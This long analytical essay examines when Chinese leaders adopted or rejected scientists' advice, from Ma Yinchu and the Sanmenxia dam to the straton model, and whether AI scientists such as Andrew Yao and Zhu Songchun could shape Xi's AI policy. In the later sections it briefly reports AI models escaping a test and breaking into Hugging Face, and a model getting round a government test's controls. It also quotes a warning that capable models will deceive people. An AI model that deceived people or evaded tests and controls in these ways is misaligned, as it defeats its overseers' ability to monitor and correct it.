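In most of the cases so far, leaders adopted roughly what a scientist had proposed. These cases cannot show why leaders listened, because the proposals leaders rejected may have had the same advantages. Suppose leaders adopt 10 of 200 proposals, and 9 of those 10 came from scientists with a patron. If 171 of the 190 rejected proposals also came from scientists with patrons, the share is 90% in both groups. Having a patron then made no difference, even though it would look essential from the adopted proposals alone.

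The famous rejections give a distorted picture too. In 1957, the economist Ma Yinchu urged birth control and the engineer Huang Wanli opposed a dam on the Yellow River. Chinese writers remember them largely because events seemed to prove them right. Leaders must also have rejected a lot of bad advice, but few people write books about the scientists who gave it.

### Ma Yinchu

Ma had better connections than most scientists who succeeded. He at first had Chiang Kai-shek's approval, but he broke with Chiang and contacted the Communists in Chongqing during the war against Japan. There he befriended Zhou Enlai and met Mao. After 1949 he became president of Peking University and sat on the standing committee of the national legislature. Centre Sèvres' *La route ardue du savoir* (2023) concludes that he had the Communist leaders' trust.

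Ma had been calling for limits on population since 1928, so he didn't take up the subject to please the Party. Korea JoongAng Daily's *The age of little emperors* reports that he warned the legislature about population growth in 1954. On 5 July 1957 the *People's Daily* printed his "New Population Theory". The South China Morning Post's *Power numbers* reports that it appeared on the front page and called for measures to encourage two-child families and hold the population at about 600 million. Ma worried mainly that a growing population would consume what a poor country could otherwise invest in machines and factories. Deng's government made a similar argument two decades later.

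Ma's two aims were not quite compatible, because a young population keeps growing for decades even at two children per couple. With the age structure in the earlier simplified example of Song Jian's model, a population of 600 million would have grown to about 860 million before growth stopped. Song could calculate this momentum, which gave his advice a technical advantage over Ma's, but Ma's plan would have been much gentler on families.

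In 1957 Mao himself suggested a state commission for birth control, so JoongAng Daily oversimplifies when it describes the paper as a direct challenge to his belief that a large population means power. The Great Leap Forward then changed what he wanted. It relied on enormous numbers of labourers, and by late 1958 Mao was worrying about having too much grain, partly because of Qian Xuesen's yield calculation. Expecting a surplus removed his most obvious reason to limit births.

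Ma refused to change his position. According to Time's *Red China*, he wrote in a theoretical monthly that more than 200 people had criticised his views and that he accepted the challenge. A later Time report quotes his promise to "perish rather than yield" and says that the authorities then silenced him. He lost the presidency of Peking University in 1960. The South China Morning Post writes that an enraged Mao fired him after the 1957 paper, but Ma was still president when he answered the 200 critics, so if Mao's anger led to the dismissal, it did so more than two years later.

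The government then adopted much of Ma's programme without him, beginning with the birth planning commission of 1964. Introvigne, in *The Rise and Fall of China's One-Child Policy*, thinks the famine led Mao to decide that Marx's criticism of Malthus might not apply to China. The popular Chinese saying that the Party wrongly criticised one man and gained 300 million people by mistake gives Ma too much weight. Even if he had kept his post, the upheavals of the Leap and the Cultural Revolution would have made a national programme hard to run, and the serious campaign of the 1970s began while he was still in disgrace.

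Tien (1980) writes that in 1979 the government began to accept Ma's view that China could not sustain population growth above 2 percent. The leaders had by then promised to bring growth below 1 percent, so they were honouring Ma for an opinion they already held. Song's projections reached them within about a year of this. Both men wanted fewer births, but Song advised the leaders when they were looking for stricter limits, while Ma kept defending his advice after Mao had lost interest in limiting births.

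### Huang Wanli and the Sanmenxia dam

The Yellow River carries huge amounts of fine soil from the plateau of north-west China. Downstream, the soil settles, raises the riverbed and causes floods. *A Lamentation for the Yellow River* (Shang 1998) traces the Sanmenxia project to a report on "harnessing" the river that reached Dong Biwu, a senior Communist official, in August 1949, before the People's Republic existed. Wang Huayun, who co-wrote the report, later ran the Yellow River Commission, which advised the government on the river. The planners hoped the river would run clear, which in Chinese tradition is a sign of a wise ruler.

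Soviet engineers designed a high dam at Sanmenxia, near the border of Henan and Shanxi, to stop floods, generate power and hold back silt. Huang, a hydraulic engineer at Tsinghua University who had trained in the United States, thought the silt would keep the dam from working. His forecast was about Tongguan, upstream of the dam, where the Wei River joins the Yellow River.

1. A river's capacity to carry silt falls steeply as the water slows. If capacity varies roughly with the cube of speed, water moving half as fast can carry only an eighth as much.
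2. A river slows where it enters a reservoir, so much of the silt settles at the upstream end instead of against the dam.
3. The deposits raise the riverbed at Tongguan. The Wei then has to flow into a higher river, so its own current slows and it drops silt too.
4. Floods on the Wei rise higher and threaten the farmland of Shaanxi and the city of Xi'an. The dam has moved the danger upstream.

In the 1950s the Yellow River carried about 1.6 billion tonnes of silt a year, or about 1.2 billion cubic metres if settled silt weighs 1.3 tonnes per cubic metre. At that rate, the Sanmenxia reservoir, with a total capacity of 16.2 billion cubic metres, would have filled in roughly 13 years if it trapped all the silt. The planners expected terraces and new trees on the plateau to keep much of the soil out of the river, but even halving the silt would have extended that time to only about 26 years.

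In June 1957 the State Council held a seven-day meeting to hear experts' views. An obituary of Huang by Probe International (2001), a Canadian group that campaigns against large dams, says most experts praised the Soviet plan, while Huang insisted the dam should not go ahead. The legislature had approved the plan two years earlier and construction had begun in April, so he was asking the leaders to abandon a project already under way.

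Huang may not have been the only doubter. Probe International (2008) reports that Wen Shanzhang also objected, and that he and Huang both preferred smaller dams. Another Tsinghua engineer, Zhang Guangdou, said in an interview reported by Probe International (2003) that he had warned of silt in Shaanxi and opposed the project from the outset. He said the project wasn't stopped because of the Anti-Rightist campaign and the power of the Soviet experts. Zhang gave this account after the dam had failed, when such foresight is easy to claim. If he is right, though, the campaign made the experts look more united than they were, so the leaders who had launched it got worse advice.

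The Sanmenxia reservoir began to fill in 1960. The leaders changed their minds and decided to store less water only after silt had raised the riverbed at Tongguan by about four and a half metres by early 1962. Engineers spent the next decade cutting tunnels around the dam and reopening outlets at its base so that silt could escape. The power station started work only in 1973, with about a fifth of its originally planned capacity. Probe International writes that operators now have to run the dam as Wen proposed in 1957.

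Wen's objection and Huang's politics make it hard to say how much Huang's forecast about the dam contributed to his punishment. The punishment is often attributed to the forecast, and Haggart (2002) writes that the authorities denounced Huang and sentenced him to hard labour after he spoke out against the dam. The 2001 obituary attributes the denunciation to his criticism of Communist rule during the Hundred Flowers period, when Mao briefly invited such criticism. Haggart also describes an engineer who supported the large dams that leaders wanted, had a smooth career and won a million-yuan prize. Whatever the exact charge against Huang, a younger engineer comparing the two careers would have learned to agree with the leaders.

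From the 1980s Huang opposed an even larger dam, at the Three Gorges on the Yangtze. He did not oppose all dams. In *Never Dam the Three Gorges*, an interview with the journalist Dai (1994), he said that a flood-control project should combine irrigation, navigation and power wherever possible. But he thought it absurd to dam the main stream of a river that carried so much sediment. Probe International (1994) describes him and two others sending the authorities "one letter after another".

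Opponents of the Three Gorges dam had many more allies than Huang had in 1957. In another text published by Probe International (1994), a member of the Party's circle of retired leaders recalls that many veterans spoke against the dam in group discussions but had nowhere to present their views. The legislature approved the dam in April 1992, though almost a third of the delegates abstained or voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Three Gorges Dam in China* (1995). The premier, Li Peng, was himself a hydropower engineer trained in Moscow, so he had less need to defer to an outside expert. Haggart reports a belief that Huang's letter to President Clinton helped turn the United States against the project.

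Probe International's *Huang Wanli's predictions for the Three Gorges come to pass* (2010) presents Huang's second warning as another success. The dam has had serious problems, including landslides along the reservoir, but less sediment has reached it than its planners expected, partly because newer dams upstream trap it. Huang's correct prediction about one river did not guarantee that he was right about the other, so a leader in 1992 could reasonably have wanted more evidence than his record.

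### Mao, Sakata and the straton

In particle physics, Mao told the scientists what to believe. He believed that matter is endlessly divisible before he had read any physicist who agreed. His doctor Xu Tao remembered him making this claim in autumn 1953, in recollections compiled by People's Daily Online. Mao often quoted an ancient saying from the *Zhuangzi* that halving a one-foot stick every day would not use it up in ten thousand generations.

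On 15 January 1955, at the meeting that approved the nuclear weapons programme, Mao asked Qian Sanqiang what protons and neutrons were made of. Qian answered that research so far had shown them to be the smallest particles, and indivisible. Mao said that he doubted this on philosophical grounds and that experiments would one day prove him right. He believed it, he said, even if the others did not. According to Xu, Mao had used almost the same closing words in 1953, so either Mao liked the phrase or one recollection influenced the other.

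At the same meeting, Mao accepted what physicists told him about uranium but rejected what one of them told him about protons. He needed to be right about uranium to get a bomb. The bomb would work the same way whatever protons consisted of, so he could follow his philosophy on that question without putting the bomb at risk.

In 1963 Mao came across an article by the Japanese physicist Sakata Shoichi, a Marxist who quoted Engels and Lenin to support his view that "elementary" particles had smaller parts. Sakata had proposed in 1956 that the proton, the neutron and a third particle, the lambda, were the building blocks of the others. In his model, two building blocks and one antiparticle make a baryon, the family of particles that includes the proton. A proton, a neutron and an anti-lambda would therefore make a baryon with a "strangeness" of +1, all of it from the anti-lambda. Nobody has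 found such a baryon, and *GGI Lectures on Exotic Hadrons* (2022) calls this a clear but wrong prediction.

Mao was interested in Sakata's philosophy, which did not depend on that prediction. On 18 August 1964 he praised the article to a group of philosophers, and the next day he told Sakata in Beijing that it was well written. On the 24th he summoned the physicist Zhou Peiyuan and Yu Guangyuan, later the leading critic of paranormal research. Zhou spent five or six minutes explaining particles with a sketch of an atom. *Talk on Sakata's Article* (Mao, 1964), the published text of the meeting, moves from the atomic nucleus to the formation of the solar system and the eventual death of Marxism. It includes no objection from either guest.

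Physicists soon made use of Mao's interest. Crease's *The obscure physics theory that helped Chinese science emerge from the shadows* describes their work, drawing on the historian Jinyan Liu, who interviewed most of the surviving participants. Thirty-nine researchers formed a group in Beijing and wrote dozens of papers in 1965 and 1966 on what protons and similar particles are made of. They called the parts "stratons" because they thought matter was arranged in layers, or strata. The government let them use computers previously reserved for urgent defence work. In July 1966 they presented the model at an international colloquium, and the introduction to the proceedings described them as applying Mao's thought to science.

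Liu believes that the physicists had little interest in philosophy and saw a chance to make particle theory respectable. She told Crease that the straton also gave them "a way to pursue quantum field theory without having to do national defence work". This is probably most of the explanation, though her interviewees had a motive to tell it that way, because after 1976 it was more comfortable to say they had outwitted Mao's politics than to say they had believed in them.

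Some of the physicists' conviction was real. In January 1980, when praising Mao's physics no longer brought much reward, Zhu Hongyuan, one of the group's leaders, gave a paper in which he still called belief in fundamental constituents an illusion and said that further layers might remain to be discovered (quoted in Friedman 1983, *Einstein and Mao*). A physicist could reach this view without Mao, because atoms had turned out to contain nuclei, and nuclei to contain protons. Liu, in *Chinese Physicists' Construction of Straton (or Mao-particle) in the 1960s*, writes that the group analysed experimental results and existing theories and connected this work with Mao's philosophy. The calculations could therefore have come from the data, and the name and the introduction from politics. Friedman also records a joke among Chinese physicists that the politics might go away if they discovered a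 particle and named it the "Mao-on".

The straton protected the physicists' subject more than it protected the physicists. The Cultural Revolution had begun two months before the colloquium, and it soon stopped their research and prevented them from publishing the proceedings in English. *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Zuoyue Wang, 2010) reports that radicals in Beijing attacked 131 of the 170 senior scientists at the Academy of Sciences. Weapons scientists generally fared better. After a mob beat the missile-materials expert Yao Tongbin to death in June 1968, Zhou Enlai ordered armed protection for several hundred weapons scientists.

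Mao was right that protons and neutrons have smaller parts, which are now called quarks. Nobody has yet split a quark or an electron. His general claim that matter can always be divided further is hard to refute, because a believer can always blame a failure on weak equipment, as Mao did in 1955. Mao did not get this belief from Sakata, but selected him as a respected physicist to cite in support of it, even though Sakata did not live in China.

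### What separates these cases from the successes?

The three cases suggest four factors that may explain when leaders overruled scientists: whether the advice fitted the leader's aims, whether the scientist had a patron, whether he had a record in weapons work, and what the leader would have to give up by agreeing. The table applies these factors to the cases in which a scientist made a specific proposal.

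| Advice | Fit with leader's aims | Patron or access | Weapons record | Main cost of agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian: missiles, 1956 | Yes | Zhou, Nie | Yes | Money, scarce specialists | Adopted |
| Ma: birth control, 1957 | At first | Zhou | No | After 1958, contradicting the Leap | Dropped, later adopted without him |
| Huang: no Sanmenxia dam, 1957 | No | None known | No | Abandoning a Soviet-backed project | Rejected |
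| Song: one-child limit, 1980 | Yes | Qian, Wang Zhen | Yes | Resentment among families | Adopted |
| Four scientists: high technology, 1986 | Yes | Letter to Deng | Yes | Money | Adopted |
| Qian: national design department | Partly | Known to top leaders | Yes | Giving experts a role at the centre | Never created |
| Pan: quantum network, 2013 | Yes | Meeting with Xi | No | Money | Expanded |

Fit with leaders' aims matches the results best, but it is also the easiest explanation to see in hindsight, because a historian can nearly always find an aim that accepted advice served. The test is fairer where there is separate evidence of the aim. Such evidence exists for Mao's support for birth control in 1957, which is recorded apart from his treatment of Ma, and for the planners' wish for a clear Yellow River. In both cases the advice failed when it conflicted with what the leaders wanted.

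Ma's case suggests that having a patron was not enough. Zhou Enlai helped Qian get staff and money for missiles, which Mao wanted, but his friendship with Ma did not keep Ma in his post. A patron could bring a proposal to Mao but had much less power to defend it once Mao had turned against it.

Scientists did not need a weapons record to win leaders' support, and having one did not guarantee support for their proposals. Pan had none and won Xi's support, while Qian had the best record in China and never got his design department. A weapons record may have mattered more to how leaders treated scientists who disagreed with them. Qian criticised the reformers' favourite slogan in print in April 1989 and kept receiving honours, whereas Ma and Huang lost their positions. But Qian was loyal to the Party in other ways, and the leaders of 1989 punished disagreement over economic method less readily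 than Mao had in 1957.

Money seems to have mattered less to the leaders than avoiding embarrassment. They gave the 863 Program more than Wang Ganchang had requested. Agreeing with Huang would have saved money, but the leaders would have had to admit that the legislature, the water officials and the Soviet experts had all been wrong. Song's plan caused extreme hardship for families, who had no say in the decision.

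Seven cases can't settle which of these explanations is right. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, and the three clearest successes, Qian's missiles, Song's limit and the 863 Program, match on the first three. Ma and Huang were also both targeted in the campaigns of 1957 to 1960, and none of the successes in the table began in those years, so perhaps Mao would have rejected any unwelcome advice then, whoever gave it. To find out, historians would need the reports that leaders read and put aside, including those from weapons scientists with powerful friends, but most of these reports are still in closed archives.

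## Does any AI scientist today stand where Qian and Song stood?

No AI scientist appears to have the standing with Xi Jinping that Qian had with Zhou Enlai in 1956, or a message as easy to act on as Song's in 1980. The two closest are Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University whom Xi praised in a 2024 letter, and Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute. There is no public record of Yao advising Xi on AI. Zhu proposed a national AGI programme in 2023, but as far as outsiders can tell, the government did not adopt it. Both also face far more competition from other experts than Qian did.

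### Six conditions for influence

The earlier cases suggest six conditions that help a scientist influence top leaders. The table marks them for the three clearest successes, then for Yao and Zhu. "Slow feedback" means years pass before anyone can tell whether the advice was wrong. It does little to win a leader over, but it protects the scientist afterwards.

| Condition | Qian, 1956 | Song, 1980 | 863 authors, 1986 | Yao | Zhu |
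|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal trust from a top leader | Yes, from Zhou | Mostly through Qian and Wang Zhen | Partly, with a private route to Deng | Public praise from Xi | None known |
| Proven achievement for the state | Only for the United States | Yes, in missile guidance | Yes, bombs and satellites | Yes, in training scientists | Not yet |
| Existing demand for the advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | For safe AI, less clearly for restraint | For strong AI, less clearly for AGI |
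| Simple quantified message | Simple, without a number | Yes | Simple, without a number | No | Simple, without a number |
| Few rival experts | Yes | Rivals had little standing | No, 200 reviewers | No | No |
| Slow feedback on error | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Existing demand is the only condition that all three older cases clearly met. Qian got his missile programme even though a missile's faults show within minutes. The 1986 letter succeeded without a number. So the gaps in the last two columns do not rule out influence for Yao or Zhu.

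Song's message would be the easiest for an AI scientist to imitate. He warned of a disaster with a size and a date (4.26 billion people in 2080), set a safe target (650 to 700 million) and identified something the government could control (the number of children per woman). In an invented AI version, a scientist might warn that models will escape human control once developers train them with a hundred times today's computing power, predict that developers will reach that point in 2029, and propose that the government set a limit at ten times today's level. A leader could act on this without knowing any computer science, but would have trouble spotting the weakest assumption, that the danger depends only on computing power. Neither Yao's best-known warning nor Zhu's proposal contains a calculation of this kind.

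### Andrew Yao and Xi's letter

Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2000. In 2004 he left a long career at American universities to teach at Tsinghua, where he now heads the College of AI. Xi's letter, sent in June 2024, was a reply to one from Yao. According to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), Yao had written about his two decades of teaching and research in China and his determination to contribute to the nation's "great rejuvenation". Xi praised Yao's service and asked him to keep looking for ways to train innovative people and to help make China self-reliant in science and technology. Xinhua's report does not mention AI risk or any opinion of Yao's about AI.

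The letter shows that Xi respects Yao as a teacher and a patriot, or at least wants to appear to. It is weaker evidence of intellectual influence than Hu Jintao's visit to Qian in 2008. Hu named one of Qian's reports and described what he had learned from it, while Xinhua's summary of Xi's letter mentions no idea that Xi got from Yao.

Yao's warnings about AI are much darker than that correspondence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him from June 2025: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He also called for attention to "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it left out Chinese statements that point the other way. Yao gave this warning a year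 after Xi's letter, so Xi was not endorsing it. However, Yao is one of the main Chinese participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from several countries discuss catastrophic risks. If Xi's staff knew about that work, they did not think it made Yao unsuitable for public praise.

A leader who respects a scientist's work in one subject can come to trust him on another, as happened when Qian wrote about grain. AI is closer to Yao's field than grain was to Qian's, because it is part of computer science, although Yao made his name in the theory of computation and not by building large models.

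MIRI also lists him among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it calls China's own AI safety institute, along with Zeng Yi of the Academy of Sciences and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of public policy. ChinaTalk judged in spring 2025 that the association seemed to exist mostly for talking to foreigners. Neither account suggests that it can give orders to a company that trains models, whereas Qian's missile academy had factories to supply it and a marshal to find it staff. Of the three leaders, Xue has had the most direct access to the Politburo on record. He has lectured to it three times, but the most recent lecture, in 2019, was on emergency management.

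Yao's chance of persuading Xi probably depends on what he asks for. If he recommends more testing and monitoring, Xi can agree without giving up much, and the officials who do the monitoring gain work. If he recommends that Chinese companies stop building stronger models, Xi would have to give up something he badly wants. Huang Wanli's objection to the Sanmenxia dam also asked leaders to give up something they wanted, and it failed. Halting AI development would set back the leadership's own plans for industry and defence, whereas the burden of Song's proposal fell on families.

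### Zhu Songchun's new "Two Bombs, One Satellite"

Zhu spent years at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China. In 2020, with state backing, he founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. CSET reports that the institute has recruited some 30 leading scientists trained at American and British universities. It chose not to build very large language models like OpenAI's, which learn by predicting enormous amounts of text. Zhu wants machines that learn many tasks from little data, as a child does. Winning state money for AGI two years before ChatGPT was an achievement, but it's unclear how high in the government his supporters were.

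In March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT appeared, Zhu submitted his proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body with more than 2,000 members and no power to pass laws. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* translates reports of it. Zhu wanted China to give AGI the status that the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programmes once had. He called AGI the "atomic bomb" of information technology and predicted that countries would compete over it for the next ten to twenty years. He said the first country to build a truly general system would hold an "ace in the hole". He asked the central government to coordinate AGI research, industry and investment funds.

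The comparison with the bomb drew on the prestige of Qian's generation, and Zhu had also used it with a friendlier audience. CSET reports that he described his own project to high-level state bodies as equal in importance to the weapons programmes. But the weapons scientists could show success by whether a bomb exploded, and nobody has agreed on such a clear test for AGI. The Chinese term for AGI adds to the problem, because writers who use it usually mean broadly capable AI rather than a machine that thinks like a person, according to a translator's note to CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. An official could therefore agree with Zhu's proposal and then spend the money on large language models, which Zhu considers a dead end.

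Something similar happened in Beijing in May 2023, when the city government published measures on general AI. One section had five items, four of them about large models. The fifth called for "new paths", including robots that learn from their surroundings and systems modelled on the brain. Zhu may have helped get that item included, though other scientists in the city also wanted it.

No national programme on the model of the weapons projects has become public since. ChinaTalk found no particular emphasis on AGI in Xi's remarks to the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Zhu, meanwhile, adopted Xi's vocabulary. The state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reports that at the 2024 meeting he called AGI a typical representative of "new quality productive forces", a phrase Xi had introduced a few months earlier. He illustrated the point with his institute's virtual child, Tong Tong, and the household services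 such systems could provide.

Zhu does not seem to think that he has won the argument either. Cai (2025) reports that in March 2025 Zhu complained of a "severely inadequate understanding" of AI among government agencies and warned of "chaotic investment". If the leadership had accepted his advice two years earlier, he would have had less to complain about, though he might still have complained to get more money.

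His message does suit the leadership in one respect. In January 2025 he argued that the United States controls the story people tell about AI by presenting big data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries cannot cross. A route to AGI that needs fewer of the best American chips is attractive to leaders whose companies have trouble buying them. But that same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong large language model, which gave China's leaders a reason to think the country could also compete on the American route.

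### Do the Politburo's lecturers tell Xi anything new?

Two other scientists have given formal lectures on AI to the whole Politburo, Gao Wen in October 2018 and Zheng Nanning on 25 April 2025. Neither Yao nor Zhu is publicly recorded as having done so. How much influence the lectures gave Gao and Zheng depends on how freely they could speak.

The preparation left lecturers little room to say anything unexpected. *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu 2007) describes the process under Hu Jintao. The relevant ministries assembled a research team, which usually had three months. Sometimes several teams prepared the same lecture, and a "bidding process" decided whose text the Politburo would hear. Other team members might write the lecturer's text. Officials then attended two or three full-dress rehearsals and corrected even his volume and pace. Staff of the Party's General Office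 told reporters that the sessions did more to get policies carried out than to improve decisions. According to Gore, Xi has since cut the usual number of lecturers from two to one.

The timing also suggests that the leaders were interested in AI before the lectures. Gao spoke a year after the government published its national AI plan. ChinaTalk points out that if officials began organising Zheng's session in January 2025, when DeepSeek was attracting wide attention, three months of preparation would have ended in April. In that case, a company's product put AI on the agenda before Zheng came to explain it.

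ChinaTalk also offers a more hopeful reading. Both lecturers have spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, and the organisers could have chosen eminent scientists who had not. On this reading, Xi prefers scientists who take the risks seriously, and the choice of lecturers is evidence of that even if officials approved every sentence of the lectures.

The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. The more strictly officials select a lecturer to match Xi's expectations, the more their choice reveals about those expectations, and the less the lecturer can have shaped them. If the hopeful reading is right, the choice of Gao and Zheng is evidence that Xi is concerned about AI, but not that either of them influenced him.

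It is weak evidence even of that. ChinaTalk cites a 2021 paper as Gao's work on AGI risk, but he lectured in 2018, so the organisers cannot have chosen him for it. Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword, but the organisers may have chosen him for his expertise in computer vision and robotics, both of which Xi's industrial policy favours. Two lecturers are also a very small sample. If half of China's senior AI scientists had voiced such worries, organisers who ignored the question would still pick two who had 25 percent of the time. If four-fifths had, they would do so 64 percent of the time.

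A rehearsed lecture can still have effects, because nobody can fully rehearse the discussion. Gore recounts that Hu asked Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations, about financial security after his lecture in February 2004, and later discussed it with him alone. Zhang Li, an education researcher, believed the heated discussion after his August 2006 lecture helped bring larger subsidies for poor rural students. Both lectures took place under Hu, and both accounts are the lecturers' own. A lecture may also lead to a government post. Lu mentions that Wan Gang had lectured to the Politburo before he became science minister.

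### When the scientists disagree

In 1956 hardly anyone in China could contradict Qian about missiles. Some demographers contradicted Song in 1980, but they lacked his computers and connections. Today, scientists of similar rank will give a leader different answers about whether large language models will lead to AGI.

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects some of these answers. Zhu says enlarging today's models cannot produce AGI, and compares China's progress with them to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. Tang Jie, who founded the model company Zhipu, thinks making models larger will keep improving them, but that size alone does not guarantee AGI. He expects machines will also need to act in the physical world. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three routes to AGI: large models,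 robots that learn by trial and error, and copying the brain. Zeng Yi believes only systems built like the brain can reach AGI.

Hannas and colleagues were looking for critics of large models and wanted the American government to fund alternatives, so their collection probably makes Chinese scientists seem more sceptical than they are. The quoted statements also date from before 2025, and some scientists may have changed their minds as models improved. Still, the disagreement is real, and the scientists' views match their interests fairly closely. Zhu founded his institute because he expects large models to fail, and Huang's academy has a large stake in copying the brain.

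This weakens the influence of any single adviser. Xi can choose the expert whose view suits him, so an adviser who agrees with him was more likely picked for that view than responsible for it. Xi also doesn't have to choose just one approach. The planners of 1956 had to prioritize either missiles or aircraft because China had too few engineers for both, but today's government can pay for several kinds of AI research at once. Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, said in March 2024 that China should explore general AI in multiple ways. Zhu can keep his institute under that policy without convincing anyone that the other approaches will fail.

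The disagreement also offers some protection against another case like Song's. If one scientist gave the leadership an alarming projection based on a single doubtful assumption, a dozen others would have the knowledge, and often a financial motive, to point out the flaw. But they might not dare to, just as physicists in 1958 kept quiet even though they could see that Qian's grain figures were wrong.

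Disagreement over method is less of an obstacle to Yao than to Zhu, because someone can warn that very capable AI may deceive people without saying which method will produce it. Zeng rejects the method behind today's large models, but he told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. If scientists who disagree about the method give the leadership the same warning, it will be harder to dismiss as one man's opinion.

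### Companies and foreign laboratories

The state employed nearly everyone in China who knew how to build a missile, but much of the expertise in large models now belongs to companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which pay for the computers and see first what a new model can do. An academic adviser is in a weaker position because he or she may learn about the newest systems months after the companies' engineers, and because the leaders have other people to ask. At the March 2023 meetings where Zhu proposed his AGI programme, the founder of the cybersecurity firm 360 asked for a Chinese counterpart to the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, and the president of iFlytek, which makes speech-recognition software, asked for a public computing platform.

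Executives have a commercial interest in what they tell the government. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Jamestown Foundation (2025) cites this as a sign that the Party-state now regards general intelligence as attainable, but a company selling AI services would make that claim whatever the Politburo thought. In a conversation published in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu said that most people in companies who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use the term to raise money. If Xi suspects the same, a scientist with nothing to sell becomes more useful to him. Few of the candidates fit that description completely, since Zhu needs funds for his institute and Tang founded a company.

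Leaders also hear about AI from other people outside the universities, so no single scientist controls what they hear. In February 2026 Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, briefed a study session of the cabinet, according to China's State Council. On 13 October 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, discussed the development and governance of AI with the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school, which Tim Cook of Apple chairs (official account in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members*, 2026). The board's members are mostly executives and business scholars, so Ding probably did not learn much computer science from them.

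The leaders can also follow foreign laboratories for themselves, whereas Deng relied on scientists to interpret Reagan's missile shield. NDTV's *Explained* reports that in September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in print that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. The leaders can now learn even of the idea that AI might destroy humanity without hearing it from a Chinese scientist. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, translates an article from the state newspaper Global Times that relayed this warning from three researchers at Anthropic.

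This weakens an adviser who only reports on what the Americans are doing. It may strengthen one who gave earlier warnings that foreign events seem to confirm, as Snowden's disclosures helped Pan Jianwei. Yao can now cite two events in addition to his arguments. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The next month a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the controls of a British government test.

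So far, though, Chinese officials seem to have treated these events mainly as a problem of hacking and national security, which Chen's ministry already handles. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP that such "warning shots" had pushed AI up the government's list of priorities. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, he also said that Beijing sees AI as something like electricity or the car, very useful and manageable through regulation. If he is right, Yao would have to convince the leaders that regulation may not be enough to manage sufficiently capable AI. A break-in that engineers detected and stopped does not prove this, and officials could even take it as a sign that ordinary security measures work.

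## Have scientists' ideas about AGI reached the leadership's own words?

Some of the scientists' vocabulary has reached Xi Jinping's speeches, but there is little sign that their beliefs about AGI have. In April 2025, Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented" and asked for early-warning systems, a little over two months after China's AI safety association had circulated a similar idea. The strongest official warning came in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, wrote that AI could threaten human survival. Xi is not known to have said anything similar.

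Historians can trace Qian's systems language from a scientist's article to a congress report to the leader's speeches. To trace an idea about AGI the same way, they would need a phrase distinctive enough to identify its source, and scientists would have to have used it before the leadership did. The order matters because experts also repeat leaders' phrases. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu Xiaohui, 2026), a *Qiushi* article by the head of a state research academy, opens with Xi's instructions on AI and his two Politburo study sessions on it. When an expert and the leader use the same words after such a session, the expert is probably quoting the leader.

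### One Chinese term, two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean AI with many uses, because *tongyong* means "general" in the sense of "for general use". This makes it harder to trace scientists' ideas about AGI in leaders' statements. A translator has to choose between the two meanings, and a subsidy for chatbots can end up reading in English like a plan to build a machine as capable as a person.

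The dispute starts with the State Council's AI plan of July 2017. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that the plan already included AGI. His main evidence is a research goal that he translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". But Chinese grammar allows "general" to modify either "artificial intelligence", which would make the goal the mathematics of AGI, or "models", which would make it AI models that work for many tasks. Johnson later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI, though the phrase he quotes contains the characters he translates as AGI elsewhere.

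He also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, a system generalises if it works on cases that were not in its training data. A spam filter that catches a new kind of fraudulent email does this, so the phrase need not refer to AGI.

The surrounding words are often the best guide to the meaning:

| Text | Wording | What it appears beside | Likely meaning |
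|---|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | "General AI mathematical models" | Other research goals | Unclear |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | "New paths" to general AI | Robots and brain-like systems | AGI, at least in part |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | "General large models" | "Industry-specific large models" | Models with many uses |
| *People's Daily* interview, January 2026 | General AI | "Super AI" | AGI |

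The clearest case is the interview in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), where the newspaper's commentator Peng Fei tells the scientist Zeng Yi that people talk enthusiastically about general AI, and then turns to super AI. The two terms mark different levels of ability, so "general AI", the lower one, has to mean AGI.

Local policies more often suggest the looser meaning. Anhui province held a national competition in "general AI" applications that attracted more than 300 project teams, presumably few of which were building a machine with human-level abilities. Shanghai's 2025 programme divided the field into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson calls this a comprehensive AGI agenda, but it could equally be a list of promising technologies.

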